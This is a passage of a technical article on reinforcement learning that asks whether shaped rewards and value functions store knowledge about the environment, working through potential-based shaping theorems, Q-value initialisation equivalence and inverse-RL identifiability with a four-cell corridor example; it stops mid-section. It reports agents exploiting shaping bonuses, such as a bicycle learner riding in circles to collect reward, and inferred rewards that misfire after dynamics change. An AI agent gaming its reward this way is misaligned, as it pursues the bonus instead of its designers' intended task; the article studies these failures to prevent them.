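# Reward shaping and value functions as stores of knowledge about the environment

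## Rewards, values and the question of where knowledge sits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to maximize the total reward. The names of the agent's parts suggest a clean separation, with the objective in the reward function and the facts about which actions lead where in a model of the environment, if the agent has one.

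In practice the division blurs, because the reward side of an agent can depend on facts about the environment. Designers add bonuses for intermediate steps that they expect to help. Agents learn estimates of future reward, which depend on how the environment behaves. Some programs learn a reward function from human choices, which reflect what people expect to happen as well as what they like. One can say that such a component contains factual knowledge, or that it is partly a forecast and the name "reward" hides this.

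### The basic terms

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) present in textbook form in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of reaching each next state from each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

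The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number for each step. It can take the form R(s), R(s,a) or R(s,a,s′), depending on whether it uses the state s alone, the action a as well, or also the next state s′. The choice of form affects what knowledge about the environment the reward function contains. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Writing this rule as R(s,a) requires averaging over the possible outcomes, so the reward for searching on a low battery becomes βr − 3(1 − β), where β is the chance that the battery lasts and r is the average number of cans that a search brings in. The reward function then contains β and r, which are facts about the robot and its office.

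A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with each later step multiplied by a further factor γ, the *discount*, which lies below 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *value function* V(s) gives the expected return from state s under some policy. Its companion Q(s,a) gives the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. A star marks the values under the best policy. The Bellman equation ties the two functions together:

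Q*(s,a) = E[R + γV*(s′)]

E is the average over next states, weighted by their probabilities under the dynamics. V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) among the actions available in s, and a terminal state, which ends the episode, has value 0. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s). Under the optimal policy, no advantage exceeds 0, and its size is the expected return the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally from then on.

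### A corridor with four cells

In an example corridor, A–B–C–G, the agent can move left or right. A wall blocks the way left from A, so the agent stays in A if it tries to move left. Entering G earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The values are easiest to compute backwards from G. Moving right from C earns 1 and ends the episode, so V*(C) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The best move from B earns nothing and leads to C, so V*(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V*(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left from C earns nothing and leads to B, so Q*(C, left) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

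| State | V* | Q* of right | Q* of left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

These numbers depend on both the reward and the layout. Raising the prize at G to 2 doubles all of them. If the prize stays at 1 but the floor is slippery, so that half of all moves fail and the agent stays put, V* drops to about 0.91 in C, 0.74 in B and 0.61 in A. A single value is also not enough to identify what produced it. On the original floor, an agent in C with a prize of 0.81 has the same value as an agent in A with a prize of 1.

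An agent that has only V* must also know where its moves lead before it can choose one. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with Q* can choose without this knowledge by taking the action with the largest Q-value in its current state, because Q* stores the results of looking one step ahead. The six Q-values in the table are enough to get an agent from A to G, even though the program contains no map of the corridor. One version of the question about knowledge is whether the table is itself a kind of map.

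### Why choices do not settle it

Correcting a bad goal is different from correcting a false belief. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, the drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Keeping it out of traffic would require correcting the map, because new instructions would not help.

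Decision theorists traditionally infer what an agent believes and wants from its choices, including its bets. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain more likely. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) shows how this inference fails when the value of the winnings depends on the event. For example, a political expert may expect a candidate to win but consider that victory such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She then has no reason to bet on that candidate, so an observer who treats her bets as forecasts will predict the wrong winner.

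Baccelli also considers a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version, he gives each outcome a probability of one half, and if she dies he will become cautious about money, so that a sum x will be worth only √x to him rather than x. He can bet on her death or on an event of probability 0.1 that can occur only if she lives. If the prize is 100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, which gives him an expected utility of 10 rather than 5. If the prize is 9, he prefers to bet on her death, which gives him 1.5 rather than 0.9. Which event he prefers to bet on therefore depends on the size of the prize, even though his beliefs are the same in both cases.

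Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so an observer can scale one up and the other down and predict the same choices. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that a high value may mean that a person thinks a state is likely or that the person prizes it. This is a practical problem for anyone who studies AI systems from outside. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to the decisions of language models, reports that at realistic sample sizes uncertain choices carry little information for separating beliefs from utilities. This finding concerns a fitted statistical model, and the paper does not claim that separating them is strictly impossible. For Markov decision processes, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns that behaviour may not show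 whether a state variable acts through beliefs, tastes or both. The paper does separate them, but only relative to a prior choice of which variables belong to beliefs and which to tastes.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is harder if the agent may also plan badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, including any errors and biases. Any reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not remove this problem, and that the observer has to add assumptions that cannot come from observation.

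The remedies therefore draw on more than choices, and Baccelli argues that any complete solution must do so. The problem seems easier for an agent that somebody has built, since its parts are labelled. A programmer can open the corridor agent and print the reward function from one file and the transition probabilities from another, without inferring either from behaviour.

The labels, though, reflect how a designer organised a program, and people use them loosely. The online essay *Reward Function Design*, discussing actor-critic agents, gives "learned reward model" and "learned critic" as other names for a learned value function. In these agents, one component chooses actions and another scores them. Such agents generally judge a complex plan by the learned value function rather than the true reward, and the two can differ in situations unlike those in training.

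### The two roles of reward

Reward can define a task or help the agent learn it efficiently. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction and describes the second kind of reward as "bread crumbs". In its example, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward function to get a learner, Bob, to pursue it. Alice may know every detail of the environment while Bob has to discover it through interaction, so her knowledge can shape the rewards she gives him. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses the established terms *extrinsic* for rewards that define the task and *intrinsic* for rewards that help the agent learn.

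Sutton and Barto say the reward should define the task and nothing else. They advise rewarding a chess program for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces even when this loses the game. In a footnote, they suggest putting prior knowledge about how to win in the initial policy or the initial value function instead. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, formalise a similar ideal. They define a goal as a preference over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, without reference to the environment. They introduce the environment afterwards, as a constraint on which histories can occur.

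In practice, however, designers often tune rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had done so for their latest reward function. Such tuning often aims at both good performance and fast learning, so the same reward function ends up serving both purposes. Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule in an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to the reward.

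They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for every step on which it is not hungry, and it cannot eat while it is thirsty. Of the experts, 53% wrote reward functions whose best policy differed from the one they intended. They typically treated reward as a rating of how good each action is in each state, which is much closer to the definition of Q or advantage than to that of reward. A learning algorithm that adds up such ratings over time can learn behavior the expert did not intend.

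The grid world is a version of one in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which used the original to search automatically for good reward functions. Drinking does not directly add to the agent's score, but of the 3,240 candidate reward functions, every one that beat the best function based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. Singh and colleagues suggest that good reward functions capture regularities that hold across environments, such as thirst preventing eating, while the value function an agent learns in its lifetime captures what is particular to its own environment, such as which corner has the water.

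When a program learns its reward from people, their feedback similarly mixes means with ends. The two are easy to tell apart in chess, where a player cares about protecting the queen only so far as this helps to win (Van Roy 2025, *Reward Learning*). They are harder to tell apart elsewhere. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy 2025) describes an AI assistant that watches its user choose vegetables over ice cream. The user may enjoy vegetables more, or may dislike them but believe that they are healthier. If health is the reason, an assistant that gives vegetables a high reward has treated the user's belief about nutrition as a taste.

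### Two views and four tests

The dispute concerns several kinds of component, and an answer for one may not hold for another. Potential-based shaping adds a bonus to the reward at each step, computed from a guess at how promising each state is. Value functions are, by definition, expectations of future reward. Other reward functions are derived from data, either from human choices or from an agent's repeated training.

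On the *containment view*, some of these components really hold factual knowledge about the environment. Zheng and colleagues come close to this view when they propose the reward function as a "locus of learned knowledge" alongside policies, value functions and models, though they mainly mean knowledge of what the agent should strive to do.

On the *labelling view*, the factual part of a reward is a belief or forecast that a designer has labelled "reward". The program may well store the fact, but the objective itself is what remains without the belief or forecast.

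Four tests bear on the choice between these views. Suppose the fact in question is that a right move from C leads to G.

- Recovery: can someone read the fact out of the component?
- Changed dynamics: does the component mislead the agent once the fact stops being true?
- Revision: does the component change when the agent meets evidence against the fact?
- Relocation: can a designer move the fact into another component with no change in behaviour?

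## What the theorems on potential-based shaping prove

Designers were adding bonuses to rewards before anyone in reinforcement learning had worked out which bonuses are safe. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it received the bonus on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

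Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. A bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal raises the reward for such a move from −1 to 2. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 for each move away from the goal, the two steps total −2, as they did before the bonus, and the agent no longer gains by moving back and forth.

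### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives a number to each state, and adds the following term to the reward of every step from a state s to a next state s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that adding this term does not change which policies are optimal, for any Φ. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

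The proof is a cancellation. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added terms, discounted in the usual way, sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows, provided that Φ is bounded. The whole series of bonuses is therefore worth −Φ(s₀), whichever way the agent goes. For the optimal values, with a prime marking the shaped problem, this gives

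Q*′(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in state s loses the same amount of value, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Advantages do not change.

An agent can still earn positive bonuses at individual steps of a loop. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people sometimes overlook this when they say loops earn nothing. The cancellation only prevents an agent from raising its total return by looping.

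The proof does not depend on the environment's dynamics, because the terms cancel along each path separately, however likely the path is. It also does not require Φ to be accurate. A designer can base Φ on the wrong goal location, or fill it with random numbers, without changing which policies are optimal.

### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that for any bonus without this form, there is some combination of dynamics and reward for which the bonus leads the agent to a policy that is not optimal for the original task. As the lecture notes *Inverse RL* indicate, this result assumes that one may pick the dynamics freely, so it does not show that every such bonus corrupts a given task.

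The four-cell corridor shows the difference. Suppose the designer gives a bonus reward of 0.1 for every move from B to C and no penalty for moving back. No potential function produces this bonus, but it does no harm in the original corridor, because an agent in C earns 1 by going right, while shuttling between C and B forever is worth only about 0.47. Now suppose the door to G sticks and only one attempt in twenty succeeds. Trying the door until it opens is worth about 0.34 from C, so the agent does better to shuttle. Without the bonus, it should keep trying the door.

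The designer could know that this bonus was safe only by knowing how well the door works. The necessity result matters for the question of where knowledge about the environment is stored because it shows that potential-based terms are the ones a designer can add safely while knowing nothing about the dynamics.

Other bonuses can also be safe with some knowledge or extra mechanisms. Bahrpeyma reviews several, including a method that Forbes and colleagues published in 2025. It uses the agent's value estimates to correct a bonus at each step, and its guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy.

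### A perfect potential and an outdated one

The theorem permits any potential, but some help the agent far more than others. Ng and colleagues considered using the optimal value function, Φ = V*. In the corridor this sets Φ to 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B, 1 in C and 0 in G. Moving right from A then earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, as does moving right from B or C. Moving left earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 from B and −0.19 from C, and bumping into the wall at A earns −0.081.

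These are the advantages from the earlier table of values, because the Bellman equation makes the average shaped reward for an action equal to its advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s). Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, use this to argue that V* is the best potential for learning. Optimal actions earn 0 on average and all others earn less, so the agent can detect a mistake immediately, though on a slippery floor it needs more than one try. If half of all moves fail, a move right from C earns about 0.09 when it succeeds and −0.09 when it fails, which averages to 0.

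An agent that picks the action with the highest average immediate reward now acts optimally. It doesn't need to plan, because V*′ is 0 everywhere and no later reward can make up for a bad move. But the designer must already have solved the task to write this potential down.

In practice designers use approximations, which often contain recognisable facts. Klassen describes one of the test problems of Ng and colleagues, a square grid in which each move gives a reward of -1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, counted in squares, divided by 0.8. It contains the goal's position and an estimate of how often moves succeed. They also tried half of this potential. As a forecast, this is absurd, because it implies that the agent needs only 0.625 steps to cover one square. The theorem guarantees the same optimal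 policies for both potentials.

Suppose a builder walls up the corridor's door at C and opens one at A, so that moving left from A now earns 1 and ends the episode. The designer leaves the old potential in place, though it was perfect before the change and is now out of date.

| Move | Reward with Φ = V*, exit on the right | Same Φ, exit on the left |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | −0.081 | 0.19 |
| A, right | 0 | 0 |
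| B, left | −0.171 | −0.171 |
| B, right | 0 | 0 |
| C, left | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| C, right | 0 | −0.1 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead now fails to reach the exit. In B it goes right, and in C it keeps bumping into the new wall, because each bump earns −0.1 and turning back earns −0.19. An agent that adds up discounted future rewards still finds the exit, because walking out from C earns −0.19 − 0.9 × 0.171 + 0.81 × 0.19 = −0.19, while bumping into the wall forever earns −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1.

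When the dynamics change, an outdated potential therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can permanently mislead a short-sighted agent and can send a far-sighted one the wrong way while it is still learning. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction in general terms, saying the theorems prove that shaping is safe for the objective but not that it helps.

### Shaping as a starting estimate

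Four years after the theorem appeared, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without touching the reward. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each state and action. After each move it computes an error,

error = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where r is the reward the agent has just received and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. It then changes Q(s,a) by the error times a learning rate α.

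Wiewiora compares two learners. The shaped learner receives the extra term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step, and its table can start at 0. The unshaped learner receives only the task reward, but its table starts at Φ(s) for every action in s. Suppose both are in the original corridor with Φ = V* and α = 0.5, and both first move left from B to A.

| | Shaped learner | Unshaped learner |
|---|---|---|
| Q(B, left) before the move | 0 | 0.9 |
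| Highest estimate in A | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reward received | −0.171 | 0 |
| Error | −0.171 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.171 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| Q(B, left) after the move | −0.0855 | 0.8145 |

The errors are equal, and both learners now rate moving left from B 0.0855 below moving right. Wiewiora proves by induction that this continues for as long as the two have the same experiences. Suppose that, at some point, every entry in the unshaped learner's table exceeds the matching entry Q(s,a) in the shaped learner's table by Φ(s). The unshaped learner's error is then

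r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum. This leaves r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), which is the shaped learner's error. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, so the difference between them remains Φ(s).

The two learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as they do under most common rules. A greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, an ε-greedy learner does the same except for an occasional random move, and a softmax learner is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates. Adding 0.9 to both entries for B changes none of these choices. It would change the behaviour of a learner that explores whenever its best estimate is below 0.5. In B, the unshaped learner would start out acting on its estimates,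 while the shaped one would start out exploring.

The appendix to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict" and stresses that the equivalence assumes a fixed sequence of samples. This assumption matters little for the learners just described. If two learners with the same history choose their next action with the same probabilities, every possible history is equally likely for both, which is the strongest equivalence possible between learners that explore at random. The criticism applies more strongly to other kinds of learner.

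Wiewiora concludes that, when there are few enough states to store in a table, designers should start the Q-values at Φ and leave the reward unchanged. Sutton and Barto likewise advise putting prior knowledge into the initial value function, and a designer whose knowledge takes the form of a potential loses nothing by doing this instead of shaping the reward.

The equivalence also explains why shaping with a good potential sometimes fails. A shaped learner whose table starts at a constant c behaves like an unshaped one whose table starts at c + Φ, so the choice of c affects learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a learner the perfect potential V* in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only c. With c at −1 or 1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps. With c at 0, it found the goal quickly but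 took much longer to settle.

The runs differ because the table's starting values affect the first few updates. If the values start too high, every action the learner tries looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it has to try them all. A poor action can look good when the values start too low, because the learner has tried it and not the others. The potential held the same perfect information in every run, but whether the learner could use it depended on the starting value, which has nothing to do with the layout of the grid.

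### Where the equivalence stops

The potential of a state that ends the episode has to be 0. The cancellation in the proof leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which does not go to 0 if the episode stops after T steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

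Setting Φ to 0 at the end of every episode helps, but dropping the bonus for the last step does not, because similar differences between the states just before the exits would cause the same trouble. Grześ extends the zero condition to episodes that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. The condition fits the reading of Φ as an estimate of future reward, because there is no future reward to estimate after an episode ends.

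Large problems have too many states for a table, so programs compute the Q-values with a neural network. One update then changes the estimates for many states at once, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that Wiewiora's result holds here. The result still holds if the designer adds Φ to the network's output as a separate, fixed term, but not if the designer trains the network in advance until its output resembles Φ, because later updates then start from different weights. The designer can still move the knowledge in Φ from the reward to the value estimate, but there it is a permanent term rather than a first guess that experience overwrites.

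Details that make no difference to the optimal policy can also greatly affect how well a network learns. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states can improve learning. They also describe a problem with potentials that vary smoothly. When Φ is positive, a step in the right direction earns a negative bonus if it raises Φ by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. In the corridor, this threshold is 0.1 at B, exactly the rise in potential from B to C. If the corridor had more cells and the potential rose by less at each one, the bonus would discourage some correct moves.

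Wiewiora's proof also assumes that Φ stays fixed. Many current methods change Φ during training, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) derives it from the agent's changing value estimates. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the original theorem to such cases in 2012. The bonus becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where Φₜ is the potential when the agent leaves s and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. The terms still cancel because the potential used when the agent arrives in a state is also used when it leaves that state.

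The equivalence with a starting estimate does not carry over, as Müller and Kudenko note, because the designer cannot fill the starting table with information the agent has not yet discovered.

Programs can easily violate the extended theorem's bookkeeping requirements. Many store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. If a program updates the potential of the arrival state in a stored move but not that of the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. If it updates both, each stored move has a valid bonus under the current potential, but the learning problem changes with every revision. Bahrpeyma concludes that the theorems commonly cited for such methods do not cover how the methods behave with neural networks and stored data.

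In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any expert's advice into a potential that the agent learns while it trains. This potential depended on the action as well as the state, and they argued that starting it at 0 would preserve the optimal policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified a mistake in their proof. The shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by the current potential Φₜ(s,a), not the initial one. Since Φₜ depends on the action, it can change which action looks best.

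They tested this in a two-by-two grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method did not find the optimal policy, even with much more exploration. Adding Φₜ back before each choice fixed this, but even with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a method that learns Q-values from the task reward alone and keeps the advice in a second table. The agent uses both to choose actions, and the weight of the advice falls to 0 during training. This agent learned faster with good advice, and in the small grid it found the optimal policy despite bad advice.

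### What moving the content shows

Wiewiora's result is the theorems' strongest support for the labelling view. A designer can keep a set of numbers in the reward function or in the initial Q-values, and under the stated conditions nobody watching the agent could tell which. As initial Q-values, the numbers are plainly forecasts of future reward, and it would be odd if moving them to the reward function made them part of the agent's goal. The original theorem also supports this view, since the designer can replace Φ with any other potential without changing what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve.

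A defender of the containment view can reply that moving knowledge out of the shaping term does not show that the term never held it. Before the move, the learner would have lost its head start if the term had been deleted, so the term must have held something useful. When Φ = V*, the shaped rewards alone are enough to identify the right action in every cell.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the shaping term is not quite a map. The rule γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) assigns a reward to any pair of states, including pairs that no move connects. With Φ = V*, it would give 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 = 0.09 for a jump from A to C, which the corridor does not allow. Nobody could learn from the rule alone that a right move from C leads to G. The layout affects the values of Φ, but the rule does not specify which moves are possible. If the designer writes the term as R(s,a) instead, she has to average over the next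 states, so the rule directly includes the dynamics.

The two learners also store their estimates differently, even though they behave identically. Suppose both train in the corridor whose exit has moved to the left, with the outdated potential of 1 for C. The unshaped learner starts with an estimate of 1 for C and gradually corrects it to the true value, 0.81. The shaped learner keeps the outdated 1 in its reward function, and its table settles at −0.19. Adding this correction to the old forecast gives 0.81, but training has changed only the table.

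A fixed shaping term is not revised as the agent learns, which counts against calling it one of the agent's beliefs. It is more like a printed map that the designer gave the agent before training. The map can contain facts, and any errors in it remain even after the agent has learned to allow for them. The containment view is therefore right in the limited sense that Φ can contain information about the environment, while the labelling view is right that this information is not part of the objective.

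That conclusion applies only to potential-based terms. The bonus of 0.1 for every move from B to C may come from a similar hunch that C is closer to the exit. A table of starting estimates cannot in general replace the bonus, because the bonus can change which policy is best. Experience would correct an overestimate of C's value, but it cannot correct the bonus, since the agent actually receives 0.1 each time.

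## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

The designer of a shaped reward knows which part defines the task and which part is the bonus, but an observer who sees only the finished agent does not. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good at earning that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann objected that the observer may not know how the agent plans. Even an observer who knows how the agent plans, has a correct model of the environment and can watch forever will find that many reward functions fit the behaviour.

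### Rewards that fit the same data

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which reward functions are consistent with many kinds of data. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data, such as the choices of an agent with that reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), we cannot tell R₁ from R₂ with any amount of this data. For each source, they list the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same.

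Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is one such change. Another is *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's next states but keeps their average under the given dynamics. It can also change the reward for any transition that never happens.

In the slippery corridor, for example, half of all moves fail. Under the usual reward, R₁, a right move from C earns 1 if the agent enters G and 0 if it slips and stays in C. A second reward, R₂, differs only in that this move earns −1 if the agent enters G and 2 if it slips. The move earns 0.5 on average under both rewards, so every policy has the same expected return under both.

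Theorem 3.1 of the paper concerns an observer who can see all of an agent's Q-values. They determine the reward function up to S′-redistribution. In other words, the observer can work out the average reward for each action in each state, but not how it divides among the next states. The calculation is the Bellman equation rearranged:

average reward = Q(s,a) − γ × average of V(s′)

For a left move from B on the original floor, this gives 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0, which is correct. But the observer has to know that the move leads to A, because an error about the layout can cause an error about the reward. Someone who wrongly believes there is a wall to the left of B would compute 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.081 and conclude that the agent dislikes the move itself.

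Usually the observer sees only the agent's choices. A perfect agent's choices show which action is best but not by how much, so researchers often assume that the agent makes mistakes in a regular way. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where A* is the advantage and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10, such an agent moves left 31% of the time in A, 15% in B and 13% in C. An observer who knows β can calculate the three advantages from these frequencies.

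The choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent determine its reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping (Theorem 3.3). These choices depend only on advantages, which shaping does not change. For example, one agent might receive a reward of 1 for reaching G, while another receives nothing there but a penalty of 0.081, 0.171 or 0.19 for moving left from A, B or C, respectively. The two agents would have the same action probabilities in every state. The theorem also covers agents that maximise the return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

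This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A reward inferred by assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent is therefore safe to use in the environment where it was inferred, provided that the agent really is Boltzmann-rational. The paper also found that if the observer assumes a perfectly optimal agent, any departure from that model can lead the observer to infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

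Other data can reveal shaping that choices do not. Suppose a judge compares short fragments of behaviour by their total reward, with Boltzmann noise. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition. Under the unshaped reward, a left step from B and no step at all both earn 0, so the judge is indifferent between them. Under the shaped reward, the step earns −0.171, and a judge with β = 10 prefers no step 85% of the time.

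### A repaired floor

Now suppose someone repairs the slippery floor so that every move succeeds. An agent with R₁ still walks to G, but an agent with R₂ never enters it, because entering gives a reward of −1 and the agent can no longer collect the reward for slipping. An observer could not have predicted this difference from how the two agents behaved on the slippery floor.

Theorem 4.2 generalises the example. For any true reward R₁, any two sets of dynamics and any table of numbers L(s,a), there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under the first dynamics, but whose average under the second dynamics is L(s,a) wherever the two dynamics differ. A reward learned in one environment can therefore be completely unconstrained in another.

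The proof comes down to two linear equations for each state and action. R₂ assigns a number to each possible next state, and these numbers must have the right average under the old probabilities and the average L(s,a) under the new ones. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

The change in the dynamics can be tiny. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a learned reward is not guaranteed to lead to similar policies even if the observer's dynamics are nearly right. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that it would. In the corridor, suppose the repair only raises the chance of a successful move from 50% to 51%. A reward of −74.5 for entering G and 75.5 for slipping in C averages 0.5 before the repair and −1 after it.

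A learning algorithm that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose these numbers. Skalse and Abate accept that such a preference can help if the true reward is also likely to be simple, but that assumption cannot come from the observed behaviour. The problem can also arise without large numbers. They describe a grid where moves often veer off diagonally, and two rewards that both average 1 for going right and −1 for going left. Once moves become reliable, one reward favours going right and the other favours going left.

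An incorrect discount causes a similar problem through potential shaping. Suppose a reward includes the shaping term 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but the agent using it has a discount of 0.8. The shaping terms from successive steps no longer cancel, and each arrival in a state s′ leaves an extra reward of 0.1Φ(s′). If Φ(A) is large enough, the agent will stay in A and push against the wall.

Theorem 4.2 assumes that the reward may depend on the next state. If the reward has the form R(s,a), there is nothing to redistribute across next states. An observer who knows the dynamics can then calculate the reward exactly from the Q-values, while choices determine it only up to potential shaping, which takes a different form for such rewards.

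### How the dynamics enter the reward

As a rule about pairs of states, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) contains no dynamics. Stored as R(s,a), the same bonus becomes an average over the next states:

γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, brings the dynamics into the bonus.

Inferred rewards can take in the dynamics in the same way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximise return plus a bonus for randomness. They proved that every reward R(s,a) that fits such an agent's policy π has the form

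R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, and v can be any function that gives a number to each state. Whichever v the observer picks becomes the agent's value function under the resulting reward. The corridor has two actions in each of three cells, so R(s,a) consists of six numbers. The policy fixes three of them, leaving one free number for each cell. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with infinitely many states and actions.

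Choosing v means deciding how much of the agent's motive is immediate reward and how much is expected future reward. If v is 0 everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), and an agent can choose well without looking ahead. The reward then includes everything the original agent had worked out about the consequences of its actions. Cao and colleagues remark that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume this kind of short-sighted agent.

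### Swapping left and right

The four-cell corridor shows what happens when a stored average goes out of date. The designer uses the perfect potential, Φ = V*, and stores the six shaped rewards (the advantages) as R(s,a). Then someone swaps the controls, so that "left" moves the agent right and vice versa.

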